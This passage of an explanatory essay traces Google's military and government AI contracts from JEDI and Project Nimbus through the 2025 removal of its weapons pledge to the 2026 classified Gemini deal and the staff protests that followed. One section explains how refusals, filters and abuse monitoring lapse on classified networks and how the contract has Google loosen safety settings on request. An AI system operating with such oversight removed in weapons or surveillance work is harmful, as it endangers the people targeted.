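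In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew from the JEDI competition because it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with the AI Principles, and because parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications. Firstpost reported that Google had only provisional certification to handle data at a "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google also complained that the Pentagon wanted a single supplier. In Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018), a spokesman said that Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several companies could have shared the work.

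The ethical reason is consistent with that complaint, because a sole supplier would have to serve the whole department and could not easily decline work that came close to weapons. But Google lacked the right certifications and was poorly placed to win anyway, so withdrawing cost it much less than $10 billion. It kept to the text of the principles here by avoiding a contract that might have led it to break them. We can't tell from JEDI whether Google would have refused the same money if it had been certified.

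Pichai had meanwhile visited the Pentagon to repair relations after Google decided not to extend its Maven work. Pete King, a Republican congressman, had called that decision "a defeat for U.S. national security".

The Pentagon abandoned JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. Using several suppliers removed Google's objection to a single-supplier contract, and the company could now choose which orders to seek. The text of the principles did not cover joining JWCC, because the contract was for general computing services and the weapons clause concerns particular applications of AI. The text might well cover an individual order, but the public cannot see what the military runs on Google's servers.

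### Project Nimbus

Google's contract with Israel was harder to reconcile with the principles. In April 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion programme to supply its ministries and defence establishment with cloud computing and AI. Google's part would run for seven years, with possible extensions to 23. The terms reportedly forbid the companies from denying service to particular government bodies, including the military, or ending service because of a boycott. Google had reserved the right in 2018 to block uses that violated its principles, but it apparently gave up much of that right under Nimbus before it knew what the uses would be.

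Google defended Nimbus as a project for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud. A spokesperson told TIME that it was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services, and that Israeli ministries had agreed to follow Google's terms of service and its acceptable use policy, which forbids violence that can cause death or injury. In an interview quoted by KQED, Pichai described Nimbus as a request for proposals from Israel's Ministry of Finance. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the Israeli agency in charge lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the project's partners.

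The evidence against Google's account grew during 2024. In April, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* revealed a company document showing that the ministry had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point into Google Cloud, and that Google had negotiated a closer partnership during the war in Gaza. The New Arab noted that neither side had signed the draft contract. However, a Google employee had asked for a copy ready for signature and commented that it would be signed offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) also connected Nimbus to arms manufacturers. The Verge described documents that became public later. In one from November 2023, a Google employee thanked a colleague for handling an IDF request. Months afterwards, employees asked for more access to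 AI tools on the IDF's behalf.

In December 2024, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported that Google's general terms of service did not cover the Nimbus deal, although Google had been relying on those terms as its main assurance. *The New York Times* reported the same month that, at least four months before Google signed the deal, its lawyers had worried that its services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

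All this makes it very hard to believe that Nimbus had little to do with the military, but it doesn't prove that Google broke the weapons clause. The tools on Google's cloud can detect faces and track objects, but none of these documents shows the IDF using them to choose a target. Google could also argue that injury was not the principal purpose of a service it also sold to schools and hospitals. The case that Google broke the surveillance clause is stronger, since the lawyers had foreseen the danger, but it too depends on uses that outsiders could not see. Several Google workers told TIME that even the company had only limited insight into how governments used its infrastructure. Google mostly got around the wording of the principles rather than breaking it, by selling general-purpose tools under a contract that left it little power to discover or stop a forbidden use.

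Some employees tried to repeat the success of 2018. In March 2024 Google fired an engineer who had shouted a protest against Nimbus at an Israeli technology event. On 16 April protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. The police arrested nine of them, and Google fired 28 employees within days. Organisers later put the number fired at 50. Google said in a statement to NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2024), that "physically impeding other employees' work" was completely unacceptable. A sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, so the dismissals don't prove that Google would have punished the tactics of 2018. The AI Principles didn't apply, because they gave employees no right to object.

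DeepMind's staff petitioned their leaders, as Google employees had in 2018. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 of them, about 5 percent of the laboratory, asked its leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to end military access to DeepMind's technology and to set up a body to prevent such access in future. One signatory said Google's statement about Nimbus was "so specifically unspecific" that nobody learned anything from it. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. Three months after the letter began to circulate, Google had met none of the letter's demands.

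## What became of the promises after February 2025?

In 2024 DeepMind's managers could still answer worried staff by pointing to Google's published rule against AI for weapons. On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles and deleted the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises.

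### What Google removed, and why

In that post, titled *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika reduced the principles to three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

Two of the four exclusions from 2018 survive in a weaker form. Google no longer excludes technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it has kept the comparison of benefits and risks that went with that exclusion. Its current *AI Principles* commit it to models whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google also used to refuse technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights, and now promises "appropriate human oversight" and other measures to keep its work in line with them. The exclusions for weapons and surveillance have no replacement.

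A Google reviewer can now approve a weapons project if the expected benefits are large enough, which the old clause did not allow. Hassabis and Manyika added that Google would consider whether a job needed custom research or relied on widely available general-purpose technology. Google used that distinction the following year to defend its agreement with the Pentagon.

They gave two main reasons for the change. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and there was now a global competition to lead in it. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development", they wrote, adding that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Ten days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that capable models now came from many suppliers, including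 Chinese ones, and that Western democratic values were under threat. He wanted Google to help defend against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but said some countries were building them.

His examples do not explain the deletion. The 2018 principles expressly allowed military cybersecurity, and a defence against a biological attack is not a weapon. Google needed to drop the weapons clause only if it wanted to consider work the clause ruled out. The point about other suppliers is stronger, because Google's refusal does less to restrain an army that can buy a similar model elsewhere. But that was also true of Maven, which continued without Google.

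Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed", and said in a later interview that nothing had changed about the principles. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this contradicts Hassabis's own announcement of the changes. Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, also criticised the company for reversing its position on military AI. Perhaps Hassabis meant that the people in charge would keep making the same decisions. That may have been sincere, but employees cannot check an intention the way they could check a contract against a published list of exclusions.

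### The 2026 classified deal

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post. Google Cloud had already announced that May that customers could use Gemini, its family of large language models, for work at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon began pressing its suppliers to accept terms allowing the government "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

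Google followed on Monday 27 April, amending its existing contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The government has not published the agreement, and most of what the public knows about its wording comes from a report by the technology news site The Information. Under the contract, as PYMNTS relayed that report, Gemini is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" them without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Google cannot veto lawful government decisions about how to use the model, and it must adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

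A company that sells a language model usually trains it to refuse certain requests and runs filters that block some of what users type or what the model produces. It can also watch for abuse and close an account. On a classified network, Google cannot see what officers ask Gemini to do, so it cannot watch for abuse, and the contract requires it to loosen the other safeguards on request.

Experts told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that the wording on surveillance and weapons places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It uses "should not", which is closer to a shared expectation than the "shall not" that contract drafters normally use to forbid something. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined. Even a binding version would be hard to enforce, because Google would first have to learn of a breach on a network it cannot see. The word "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to, since American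 agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into profiles of individual citizens.

OpenAI's contract appears to be somewhat stricter. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that it seemed to guarantee the government would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, a guarantee Google's deal lacked. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other passages might undo the assurances.

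Google said it was giving the Pentagon access to its models, not developing custom ones, and called this a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson added that the company still agreed with the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Google might have defended the deal similarly under the 2018 principles, since injuring people is not Gemini's principal purpose and the company had already sold general-purpose tools to Israel's government while the weapons clause was in force. But the clause would at least have given employees a published promise to cite when objecting to a customer that uses classified networks for purposes including weapons targeting.

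### Petitions, a 25-page proposal and resignations

Turner had started campaigning two months before Google signed. In late February 2026 he wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose such a deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Turner had concluded that Google would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary researchers, but that losing Dean, who also helped lead the Gemini project, would do it serious harm. On 9 March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in a case on which Google had stayed publicly silent.

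Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could offer the Pentagon. The language would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, the chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. Pichai could overrule its advice, but an annual report to Google's AI staff would record each time he did. To make the idea easier to accept, Turner gave Google Cloud two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

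Google never formally rejected the proposal. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and some of their junior colleagues reviewed it. Turner writes that the senior staff never got back to him, and a few weeks later Google signed the deal. He learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 at night.

That same Monday, hundreds of employees had sent Pichai a letter. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that Google would have to "reject any classified workloads" to be sure of avoiding association with "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses. Early counts range from 580 signatures to a little over 600, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan a week later that the total had reached about a thousand. The 2018 letter eventually had nearly 5,000. The 2018 protesters also had a year before the Maven contract expired, whereas the 2026 signatories opposed a deal that Google signed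 the day they sent their letter.

Turner left on 9 June. Days later, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, was quitting over the company's military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called the limits in the contract "meaningless weasel words", resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). The BBC also reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI Principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

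Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped work the day after the deal became public, using up sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because Google's employees sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, a Google executive told British staff in early November that the company would not enforce the promise against former employees who criticised it, a real concession that did not change the contract.

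### Jeff Dean and the 2018 pledge

Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the deal appears to break it, and that signatories still at Google should explain how their position is consistent with the pledge, say why they no longer hold to it, or quit. There is no public evidence that any autonomous weapon uses Gemini. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought today's language models were too large and slow to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for future systems. But it is hard for the signatories to be confident that they are not supporting such weapons, because Google has agreed not to control what the military does with their work.

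Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because if he had, the contract would contain at least one binding limit. But the Pentagon could have refused Google such limits even if Dean had made the threat, since it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on them.

Dean left on 5 August. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest. The same day, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Turner welcomed Dean's exit as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that nothing public connects it with the Pentagon deal. Google's investment suggests that they parted on good terms. Google's AI division had other troubles that summer. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes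 late models and exhausted engineers, and says that star researchers were leaving for rivals about to go public.

### The drone competition

A few months earlier, on 11 February 2026, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, although its proposal had been selected. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. A longer version of the story, reposted as UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, says that commanders would steer the swarms with spoken orders such as "left", and that later stages of the contest covered sharing information about targets and "launch to termination".

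This is good evidence that somebody at Google could still stop a weapons project a year after the weapons clause disappeared. But the company gave only practical reasons, which avoided committing it to refuse the next such contest. It told the government that it lacked "resourcing", and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was focusing on projects where its models were most effective, without addressing the ethics review. Google had also submitted a proposal, which would have been very hard to justify under the 2018 rules. Even Anthropic had applied, judging that its proposal stayed within its own limits, but the Pentagon did not select it.

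A reviewer could tell from the drone contest's description that it was weapons work. The classified deal has no comparable description of what officers will do with Gemini, so a review before signing can't catch a harmful use that somebody thinks of later.

*The New York Times* reported on 18 March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. A former official said that the Google signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had added to the worry that the company might back out again. The protesters may therefore have slowed the deal by making officials nervous, even though they failed to persuade their own managers.

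### Why the employees lost this time

Google's employees had less power in 2026, and refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for the company. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, told Fortune that technology companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought AI might even replace engineers. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs are less likely to risk their own. Researchers with the rarest skills still had bargaining power, and Google was paying some of them large bonuses to stay. But they had many other reasons to leave, and few publicly threatened to do so over the Pentagon deal.

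Organising was also harder because many of the old mailing lists and forums were closed. Liguori says moderators deleted links she shared to news about Project Nimbus if the text contained the word "genocide". Turner could still reach colleagues through a DeepMind discussion group. When he criticised the Pentagon's demands there, more than 125 of them responded with a heart, and he wrote to them privately to collect signatures for his petition. But Google had not told its staff about the negotiations, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan said some colleagues did not know there was a letter to sign.

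By April 2026 Google's rivals OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, whereas in 2018 Google's executives could say only that Amazon and Microsoft were competing for the same work. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for classified networks. An engineer who wanted to leave in protest therefore had fewer leading laboratories to go to. OpenAI had also taken most of the public anger. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed about two months later and attracted much less attention, so its employees lacked the bad publicity that had helped them in 2018.

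The threat of retaliation was probably the most important change. In Belfield's terms, the government could now hurt Google more than Google's employees could. When Google gave up Maven, it lost a small contract and a congressman complained. In 2026, Google had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, some of which were large commercial customers. A judge later described that treatment as illegal retaliation, but a company deciding whether to sign could not count on winning in court.

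But fear can't be the whole explanation. Google removed the weapons clause a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and after signing the deal it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military. Its managers seem to have already wanted more of this business, and the threat gave them another reason to ignore the letter.

Some of DeepMind's British staff have since turned to employment law. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported in May that they were trying to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to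 confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The bargaining unit would cover about 1,000 people, and the law would require Google to respect the result. But in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the request Google had turned down as one for collective bargaining over pay, hours and holiday. Those rights would give union members some protection when they objected to military work, but would not oblige Google to negotiate over the work itself.
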